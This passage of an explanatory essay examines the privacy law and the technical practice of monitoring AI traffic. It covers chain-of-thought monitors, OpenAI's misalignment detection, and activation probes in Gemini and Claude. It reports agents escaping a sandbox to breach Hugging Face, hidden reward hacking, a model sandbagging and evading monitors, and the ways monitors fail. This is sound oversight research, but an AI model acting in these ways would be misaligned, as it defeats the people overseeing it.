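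That exemption lapsed after 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that Parliament had rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228. A replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), and applies until 3 April 2028. In *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* (2026), the digital-rights group EDRi counts the new protection for encryption as a success, although it regards the scanning as mass surveillance.

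The terms, as the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) prints them, are far more specific than anything in Article 5 of the GDPR:

- Providers may scan only to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse material and to detect and report the solicitation of children.
- They may not scan audio, or any messages with end-to-end encryption.
- Text scanners may look for patterns that point to abuse but must not be "able to deduce the substance of the content".
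- Providers must carry out an impact assessment and consult the regulator beforehand, with a grace period for technology already in use.
- A person must confirm a suspicion of solicitation, or material that nobody has identified before, before the provider reports it. A match with a known image needs no such check.
- Providers may store suspected material for 12 months at most and must delete everything else at once.

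Much of the detail still depends on standards. The scanning must be "strictly necessary" and use the least privacy-intrusive technology in the current state of the art. The regulation lifts only the ePrivacy restriction, so the provider still needs a legal ground under the GDPR.

Providers that promptly delete the items a scanner didn't flag can't go back later to see what it missed. They can still work out the false positive rates they must publish, because they calculate those from the flagged items.

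The regulation probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot. It applies to "interpersonal communications services". Arthur Cox's *Changes for over the top communications services* quotes a definition under which these services enable an exchange "between a finite number of persons", and a chat with a model involves only one person. A group chat that includes a model looks more like a covered service, since several people are writing to each other. The EU's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, does not settle whether this regulation covers chatbots.

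If this reading is right, chatbot providers are where webmail companies were before December 2020, with the GDPR as the main limit on their scanning. The company that carries the patient's email to the clinic may not use a text scanner that can work out what she means, yet the AI provider could later run a language model over the same email for that very purpose. Extending the current exemption to chatbots would therefore tighten the law for their providers. It would also leave them without permission to look for weapons or cyberattacks, because the exemption covers only one kind of harm.

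### Reading and keeping under American law

If the clinic were in Ohio, the federal Wiretap Act would apply. The Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of electronic communications in transit, with exceptions. One exception allows interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Another lets a communications provider's staff intercept messages when that is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property".

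The protective exception covers the provider's own rights and property, so it fits attacks on the provider but is poorly suited to a plot to poison a stranger. An AI provider will more often rely on consent, or argue that it intercepts nothing because the user sent the message to its model.

The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts access that the service provider authorises. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied this exemption to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on the company's own server. The act restricts who a provider may share messages with, but it sets no general limit on how long the provider may keep them or how often its employees may read them.

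Providers therefore rely mainly on their terms of service to establish users' consent, and courts sometimes read those terms narrowly. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case about Google's scanning of Gmail messages for advertising. Google's terms said that it might screen content, but the judge found that this suggested screening for objectionable material, and that users who accepted it had not agreed to scanning for advertising. People who wrote to Gmail users from other services had not accepted Google's terms. The judge's reasoning is close to purpose limitation, although it rests on consent.

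State law can be stricter. California's wiretapping law generally requires everyone in a conversation to consent. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies that used Google's AI customer-service tool sued Google for listening in. The federal court let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, which could make it a third party rather than the companies' tool. The decision came at an early stage, and other judges apply a different test. But a provider that monitors a customer's traffic for its own purposes may also face this risk, since the patient whose messages are in the clinic's inbox is in much the same position as the callers.

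Users can also lose legal protection for their chats when a provider's terms let it read them. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to others. A court order also overrides a provider's promise to delete chats. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs.

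HIPAA gives health data more protection, but only when clinics, insurers or companies working for them hold the data. A company that handles patient data for a clinic or insurer must sign a business associate agreement, and may use the data only as the agreement permits or the law requires. When the agreement ends, the company must return or destroy the data if feasible. Under federal guidance, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data for a clinic or insurer is a business associate even if it does not have the key.

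A business associate agreement may also let the company use patient data for its own "proper management and administration". It is unclear whether this covers a search for misuse across all customers. It seems to cover protecting the service from hackers, but probably not training the next monitor on the lithium transcript. The clinic's lawyer would be wise to have the agreement name safety monitoring and set its limits. If the patient had typed the same facts into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA would normally not apply.

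| Question | GDPR | EU exemption for message scanning | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may software read? | Standard: what a stated purpose requires | Rule: unencrypted, non-audio messages, for one purpose | Rule against interception, with exceptions for consent and protecting the service |
| How long may the provider keep it? | Standard: no longer than necessary | Rule: 12 months at most after a suspicion, otherwise immediate deletion | No general limit |
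| When may a person look? | Standard: when necessary for the purpose | Rule: a person must check new material before a report | No general limit inside the company |
| What about health data? | Rule: prohibited without a listed exception | The GDPR's rule still applies | Rule under HIPAA: only permitted uses, where an agreement applies |

### Duties to monitor and duties to minimise

Other laws push providers to monitor more closely. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and to track and report serious incidents. The act doesn't require them to store every prompt, and the GDPR still applies in full.

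The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary 2025 document that providers can use to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to monitoring after release, and its examples of methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logging and monitoring hidden chains of thought. Signatories are also expected to give independent evaluators access to a model's chain of thought where one is available. The chapter thus supports inspecting reasoning, but it doesn't specify how long providers may keep a real user's reasoning traces or which employees may read them. For serious incidents, signatories should keep their documentation for at least five years.

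Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to bring ChatGPT into compliance with the strictest tier of duties under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks and undergo an independent audit every year. The audits could eventually provide some of the outside checks that customers now lack, but they concern duties under the act and may not examine the monitoring of business traffic. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they carry, so a provider can't cite it as an order to read everything.

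American authorities make similar demands. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and how they use personal information from the chats. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and following one probably requires software that scans chats for signs of such thoughts.

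When the duties conflict in Europe, a provider can cite the AI Act as its legal ground only for processing the Act requires, because the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation. A duty to report serious incidents justifies keeping evidence of an incident, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping 300 million conversations in case they contain one. The code of practice provides even weaker support because signing it is voluntary.

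Fairness to wrongly flagged users also conflicts with their privacy. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If a classifier's flag would close a person's account, that right is a reason for an employee to read the conversation first and for the provider to keep it long enough for an appeal, but both steps expose more of what the person wrote.

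Providers can reduce some of these conflicts by separating records of events from content. When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, organisations that use such systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The high-risk list includes emergency patient triage, and a regulator might decide that this covers an agent that marks patients' emails "urgent". The clinic could then keep the time, model version, tool calls and resulting label for six months, but delete the patient's words and the agent's reasoning about them within days. After the deletion, it could no longer show why the agent had marked her message urgent.

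## Monitoring a model's chain of thought

The clinic's agent gave its reasons for the label "urgent" only in its chain of thought. A provider looking for misbehaving agents may also need to read the chain of thought, because the same action can come from very different plans. An agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up as the user asked or hiding a failed test. The reasoning often shows which, but it also shows whatever the agent has noted or guessed about the people in its files.

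### Why models write their plans down

Korbak and colleagues expect plans to appear in the chain of thought partly because a model has nowhere else to work them out. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, so a result from a high layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. The model therefore uses the chain of thought as working memory for a long series of dependent steps, much as most people need paper for long division.

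Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't need, but training can change this habit. The need for working memory is a firmer basis for monitoring, though it applies only to hard tasks. For example, a model would probably need a lot of reasoning to copy its own weights to an outside server unnoticed, but almost none to falsely report that a job is finished. Even on hard tasks, this need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, and the incriminating part may be missing.

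In practice, models' chains of thought have often included explicit reasons for their actions. Korbak and colleagues give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that saw only the transfer would have little reason to stop it, since agents also make legitimate payments. The reasoning shows that the instruction came from a website rather than the user.

### Testing what a monitor can find out

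In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is doing harm, from what the monitor sees. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

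To score a monitor, the researchers needed cases where they knew the truth without relying on the reasoning. They built three kinds of evaluation:

- **Intervention evaluations** change one thing in the input and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from case data, with or without the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. If adding the guess changes the answer, the monitor should find signs of its influence.
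- **Process evaluations** use problems that have only a few routes to the right answer. For a physics question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, experts listed three valid routes. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to tell that it took one of them.
- **Outcome-property evaluations** use situations where the result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor should find evidence of that.

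The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it does not flag). A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores about 0.98.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because the researchers can't tell which individual answers the intervention caused. In their example, a model answering a four-option multiple-choice question picks a particular option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to it. At least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, must then be due to the hint, so a monitor that flags 71% or more of them gets the maximum sensitivity score. But in this example the model followed the hint in 80 of the 85 cases and guessed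 in the other five, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the maximum score.

Guan and colleagues then varied what the monitor could read. It performed middlingly when it could read only the tool calls, tool results and final answer. It did significantly better with only the chain of thought, at every level of reasoning effort they tried, and generally did best when it could read everything. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can sometimes get similar capability and better monitorability by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this costs more to run.

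The results may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than other companies' agents, because all the monitors were OpenAI models. The benefit of seeing the reasoning also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was relatively easy to monitor from its actions alone, but it was the hardest of the tested models to monitor when the monitor saw its reasoning. Monitors did badly on tasks where the agent only had to claim falsely that it had done the work, as the argument from working memory would predict.

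G-mean² is also a poor measure of a monitor's effect on privacy. Guan and colleagues chose it because it does not change when misbehaviour becomes rarer, which lets them compare models that misbehave at different rates. But when misbehaviour is rare, most of the conversations a monitor flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 conversations in 10 million contain misbehaviour, and a monitor correctly classifies 99% of those and 99% of the harmless ones, which gives it a score of 0.98. It catches 99 of the 100 but also flags 99,999 harmless conversations, about a thousand for each real case.

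In several of the misbehaviour tests, the monitors had rather low true negative rates. The researchers had not tuned them for ordinary traffic, and in their experience false positives had not been a major obstacle for deception monitors on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. A provider that wants to read customers' reasoning should publish the false positive rate on customers' traffic, which may be quite different from internal coding traffic.

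### How OpenAI watches its own agents

OpenAI monitors its coding agent, Codex, when employees use it. In March 2026 the company described a monitor for its internal coding agents that could take up to 30 minutes to review a session and covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. That July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, which was not part of that traffic, escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its misalignment monitors were not active in those evaluations.

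OpenAI has since expanded the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first uses probes, which read activations. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, internal Codex traffic skips this layer and goes straight to the next one. For an employee who asks Codex to fix a bug, the process runs roughly as follows:

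1. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
2. If it flags something, an investigative agent examines the case. This agent can read the whole history, including the parts that the coding agent has since summarised, and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
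3. For sensitive workloads, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person.
4. The most urgent alerts go to the security and training teams.

A single turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports another time limit, from August, under which a flagged process stops if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes. This gives the company a reason to have someone review alerts quickly, since an unreviewed false positive interrupts real work.

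The evidence that the expanded system works comes mostly from OpenAI. Diario TI reports that when the company replayed the July incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In a real case in September, they detected a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But outside reviewers who examined the system in July and August found gaps. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

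### What this means for employees and customers

OpenAI uses software to monitor all internal Codex traffic, including employees' instructions, which the monitor needs to recognise misbehaviour by the model. If an employee pastes in a salary list or asks for help with a complaint about her manager, the monitor receives that too.

The investigative agent has two versions. One looks for security incidents that need intervention, such as an agent accessing a system without permission. The other looks for behaviour that alignment researchers would find worth studying. The second criterion is much looser, because a harmless but odd session could meet it. If researchers keep such sessions, an employee's words may stay on file because the monitored agent did something strange.

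Anthropic also monitors its employees' use of Claude Code, according to its February 2026 risk report. An employee at either company who needs the tool for her job can hardly refuse to be monitored. It would help to have a categorical rule that the company may use flags to judge the agent but never the employee, with a short list of exceptions such as theft of model weights. Without such a rule, the company could easily start using a monitor that records every instruction to track who works hard and who complains. That change of purpose would also be hard to reconcile with the GDPR for staff in Dublin.

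In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can trust the record. The guidelines cover training, not everyday use. But if a company stored its employees' sessions this way, it could not remove a salary list pasted in by mistake until the storage period ended.

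Customers now face similar monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) says it added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, through a system that parallels the internal one. If the clinic's agent runs on Astra, a monitor could therefore inspect its reasoning about the patient's lithium and possible pregnancy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

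An agent that works for hours can do something harmful through a series of steps that each look fine, which is a practical reason to monitor whole tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had not captured, then added monitoring across the whole course of a task before restoring limited access. However, such monitoring requires keeping the text available for at least as long as the task lasts, which may be indefinitely for an agent that sorts a clinic's inbox.

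### Why graders may not see the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another language model. OpenAI prohibits showing the chain of thought to automated graders.

If a grader takes off points whenever a model's reasoning contains "Let's hack", the model can raise its score either by no longer hacking or by hacking without writing the phrase. The grader can't distinguish the two if the hack itself is hard to spot, so training may reward the model for leaving its hacking out of its reasoning. A monitor that later reads the reasoning would then miss the hacking.

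To test whether their evaluations would detect such damage, Guan and colleagues rewarded small models for uninformative reasoning. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the reasoning became much shorter. In another run, they penalised the model only for mentioning three particular topics, including cheating on its tasks. Monitorability fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations but did not fall in general. They suspect the effect was small because the topics seldom came up in training.

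OpenAI restated the rule in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines keep reasoning away from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade monitoring.

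Under this rule, a company may read an agent's chain of thought to catch misbehavior but may never use it to set the reward. Unlike most rules for monitors, it mainly protects the monitor rather than the user.

Developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's reasoning during training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation, reports that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. It also mentions a similar error at Anthropic that affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether its mistake had damaged monitorability. Developers can, at least in principle, count breaches this exactly by checking which text each grader received.

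The rule doesn't remove all pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give nicer answers can also make its reasoning look nicer. If developers use a monitor to find tasks where models cheat, and then repair those tasks, they may, over several training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor can't see. Some methods also openly break the rule. Guan and colleagues note that deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety policies, includes one step that rewards the content of the reasoning.

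Korbak and colleagues don't want an absolute ban on direct feedback on reasoning either. Such feedback might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, and a ban would prevent developers from finding out. Allowing exceptions seems right for research. For products, the developer decides for itself whether an exception is justified, so it should at least publish what it graded and how monitorability changed.

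### Personal data in the reasoning

The rule against graders reading the chain of thought makes it harder to keep personal details out of that reasoning. Green and colleagues found that telling models to write placeholders for these details mostly failed. Training models to leave the details out would be the natural remedy, but a grader would have to read the chain of thought to reward placeholders.

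The experiment with three penalised topics offers some hope that a narrow penalty has only narrow effects. If so, a developer might train a model to write "the patient" in place of a patient's name without teaching it to hide its plans. But the penalty rarely applied in the experiment, whereas personal details come up constantly in a clinic's traffic. Before a provider relied on this training, someone would have to test it with a penalty that applied at a realistic rate, and measure monitorability before and after.

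A provider can avoid the conflict by editing a copy of the reasoning. The model reasons freely, and separate software replaces names and dates before anyone stores the text or a monitor reads it. The model doesn't learn from the edits because nothing goes back into training. The software would have to replace details consistently so that a monitor could tell Patient A from Patient B without knowing their names, and notice if an agent opened the wrong patient's record. The edited text would still contain the diagnosis and the agent's guess about a pregnancy, and the tests on clinical notes showed that software for finding names misses some of them.

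In 2025, Korbak and colleagues urged developers to invest in monitoring the chain of thought for safety reasons, but they said little about the people whose data it contains. One could object that nobody agreed to have a model's guesses about them inspected. For the great majority of traffic, which no monitor flags, there is a fairly convincing reply: the provider's computers already produced the guess, so a second program that reads and immediately discards it adds very little intrusion. That reply fails once a flag sends the text to storage or to a person, which makes the false positive rate the most important factor at that stage.

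Another objection is that monitors see more than they need. The results of Guan and colleagues partly support this objection. Their monitor did better with the reasoning alone than with all the actions and answers but no reasoning, so a provider could withhold the patient's record and her email and still catch more than an action-only monitor would. The provider would lose some detection, because the monitor that saw everything generally did best. The patient would also gain less privacy than it seems, since the reasoning repeats much of her record.

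Preferring long reasoning also conflicts with data minimisation. A model that reasons for longer is usually easier to monitor, but it has more opportunities to repeat private facts and draw conclusions from them. Guan and colleagues found that asking the agent follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies, also improved monitorability, but this creates more text about the same patient. A provider could limit the exposure by asking such questions only after a flag.

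An outsider can test much of a model's monitorability without seeing any customer conversations. Guan and colleagues used de-identified patient data for their diagnosis tests and invented user memories for a test of demographic bias. OpenAI later released datasets and code from the evaluations so other developers could report comparable results, though some of the tests depend on private or restricted data.

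### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Many providers do not show users the full chain of thought. Guan and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison because customers who build on them receive only summaries of the reasoning.

Providers have commercial reasons to hide a model's full reasoning from users, since a competitor could use it to train its own model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Hiding the reasoning can also help keep it useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues explain that if users could read it, developers would face strong pressure to make it "look safe" and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble. For example, a user might make a privacy complaint about an embarrassing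 guess the model wrote about them. The easiest response would be to train the model not to write such things, which could also teach it to hide its plans.

Visible reasoning would also let users notice and report problems, so Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way. If the reasoning is hidden, the clinic is responsible for the patient's data but can't read what its own agent wrote about her, while the provider's monitor can. A summary of the reasoning may leave out the suspected pregnancy, and the clinic would not know it was missing.

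Zero data retention complicates matters further, because an agent that uses tools needs its earlier reasoning for the next step. Normally the provider can store the reasoning between requests. Under zero data retention it may not, so OpenAI lets the customer carry it in encrypted form:

1. The model reasons and requests a tool call, such as opening the patient's record.
2. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning, sends it to the clinic's software with the request and keeps no copy.
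3. The clinic's software opens the record and sends back the result together with the encrypted reasoning.
4. OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next step and discards it.

OpenAI holds the key throughout, so the clinic is storing a file about its patient that it can't open. If she asked for a copy of everything the clinic held about her, it could not give her the file's text. With customer-managed keys, by contrast, the customer controls whether anyone can read the stored content.

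Encryption also leaves the reasoning readable to a monitor while the model is running, but it prevents the provider from searching the reasoning later, because the provider has no stored copy. A monitor that checks each step as it happens loses little. To reconstruct a task from last week, an investigator would need the clinic to have kept the encrypted files and to be willing to hand them over.

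### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026 the outlook for monitoring seemed good. Guan and colleagues had followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a drop in the middle of one run. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models struggled to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't follow such an instruction will probably struggle to disguise its plans.

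The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models tested succeeded in controlling their chains of thought less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's newest model, controlled only 0.3% of its 10,000-character chains of thought. One model wrote "Oops" after using a forbidden word, then used the word four more times.

Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the internal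 monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

In most of these tests, people told the model to hide, so the results show what Astra can do, not how often it hides unprompted. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

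That last result is hard to interpret on its own because monitors produced the flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 90. If the monitor flags only 45 of Astra's tasks, Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor still catching 90%, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching only 45%. OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope. But when a model becomes harder to monitor, a drop in flags is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

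The older claim that models can barely control their reasoning is out of date for OpenAI's strongest model. Reading the reasoning may well still have an advantage over watching actions alone, since a less informative chain of thought can still be informative, but Guan and colleagues measured that advantage on models from 2025, and its present size is uncertain. Their method has held up best, because this kind of regular measurement revealed the decrease.

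Lower monitorability also weakens the case for reading customers' data, because a provider will find it harder to pass the GDPR's necessity test if the reasoning reveals less about misconduct. The harm to a patient's privacy may not shrink to match. Her diagnosis helps the agent do its job, so the agent is likely to keep writing it down even if it has become better at leaving out a plan to cheat.

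Astra's design adds a longer-term concern. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which can send information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. A model can therefore take more steps without writing anything down, which weakens the argument from working memory. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies following OpenAI and going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Korbak and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that developers weigh monitorability before adopting a new architecture and explain the decision publicly if they release the model. A model that reasoned entirely within its layers would not write down its plans or the patient's diagnosis, but its activations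 could still contain both.

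## Monitoring a model's activations

A language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, in each layer for every token it processes, so a probe can check them for signs of harm before the model has written anything. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. They also seem more private than a monitor that reads text, since nobody could recognise a patient by looking at the numbers.

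### How a probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function, σ, then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for the bias. In a real model *h* has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Take h = (2, 1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1:

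1. Multiplying and adding gives 1 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 = 1.5.
2. Adding the bias gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
3. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62.

The probe therefore estimates the probability of harm at about 62%. The monitor flags the text if its threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. Engineers find the weights and bias by training the probe on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of those examples.

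A prompt produces one set of activations per token, and the probe has to combine them. Suppose a million-token prompt contains ten harmful tokens that each score 6 before the sigmoid, while every other token scores −2. The average is almost exactly −2, so an averaging probe does not flag the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (January 2026) found that an averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks they had placed in very long prompts. Probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens can wrongly flag harmless prompts, because a longer text has more chances to produce a stray high score. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design they chose for further tests averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

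### Probes in Gemini

The Google DeepMind team wanted to catch people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the probes with Gemini models that followed written instructions to monitor the text of each prompt.

| Error | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
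| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a direct request for an attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack that another model has disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers combined their test results into one weighted error rate, in which a false flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. These figures support the paper's claim that the best probes are comparable to language models, but not the stronger claim in one caption that the probe performs better. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper.

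Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone, although the margins of error overlap. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, fewer than 10%, to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Those probes may have different error rates, but at the research probe's false-positive rate of 0.7%, a provider handling 10 million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag 70,000 of them.

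### Probes in Claude

Anthropic has developed probes to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, used separate models to read the text. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in a sample of chats by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a probe in front:

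1. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange.
2. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the text of the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, taken before the sigmoid, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

For example, if the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −4, the result is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15, or slightly less than even odds of harm. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a fairly high probe score.

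In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic without letting it decide what users received, a setup called shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of classifiers. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

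At those rates, 550,000 of every 10 million exchanges would go to the text classifier, and 5,000 would be refused. If a clinic's traffic resembled the average, the classifier would read about 55 of every 1,000 exchanges it had each day. This is an improvement over a system in which a separate model reads everything. But both companies' designs use activations to decide whose text gets a closer reading, so a provider that uses probes may still read customers' text.

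Newer methods are meant to flag harm before it appears in the answer. *AERIC* (2026) describes a small probe that estimates, at each token, whether a harmful passage is about to begin. The probe lowers its harm score when the reply looks supportive, so that it doesn't flag every conversation about distress. In a test on harmful advice, it scored a harmful example higher than a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 82% for a separate guard model. The probe slowed the answer by 2.3% and the guard model by 79.4%.

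These tests used small open models. In some tests, the researchers set the threshold so that it could flag up to 10% of safe examples in the tuning data, which would be far too many for a large provider. Early flags are also hard to check because they concern text the model hasn't written yet. If the provider stops the answer, a reviewer who opens the conversation may find nothing wrong and have no way to tell whether the flag was right.

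### What remains after the score

A probe doesn't need to store activations. While Claude writes, Anthropic's probe updates one running score with each token. If the new token and the old score count equally, a running score of −2 followed by a token that scores 4 becomes 1. The provider can discard each token's activations as soon as the score is updated. The design also allows the provider to keep the activations, only the final score, or nothing at the end.

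Storage costs discourage providers from keeping all of a model's activations. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token email produces about 262 megabytes of activations, while the email itself takes up a few kilobytes. But one layer needs only about 8 megabytes, and can be enough to recover the text. Providers also temporarily cache some internal numbers to speed up later replies, and Nikolaou and colleagues name a leak of such a cache as one way an attacker could obtain those numbers.

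Keeping only the score protects the patient's privacy better, but leaves little evidence if the clinic disputes a flag. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.62 whether the agent was discussing poisoning or a safe dose of lithium.

Engineers also need text to build probes, even if the probes then run only on activations. Kramár and colleagues drew part of their training and test data from Google users' prompts, after removing personal information. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so engineers have to train a new probe when the provider replaces that model. This gives the provider a reason to keep labelled conversations for years, and its promises about activations may not cover them.

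### Recovering text from activations

Nikolaou and colleagues showed that someone who has a model and its activations at every position can turn those activations back into text, so activations are no more private than text to someone with that access. In principle, the activations at the last position alone identify the whole prompt, but the paper leaves an efficient method for recovering the prompt from them to future work.

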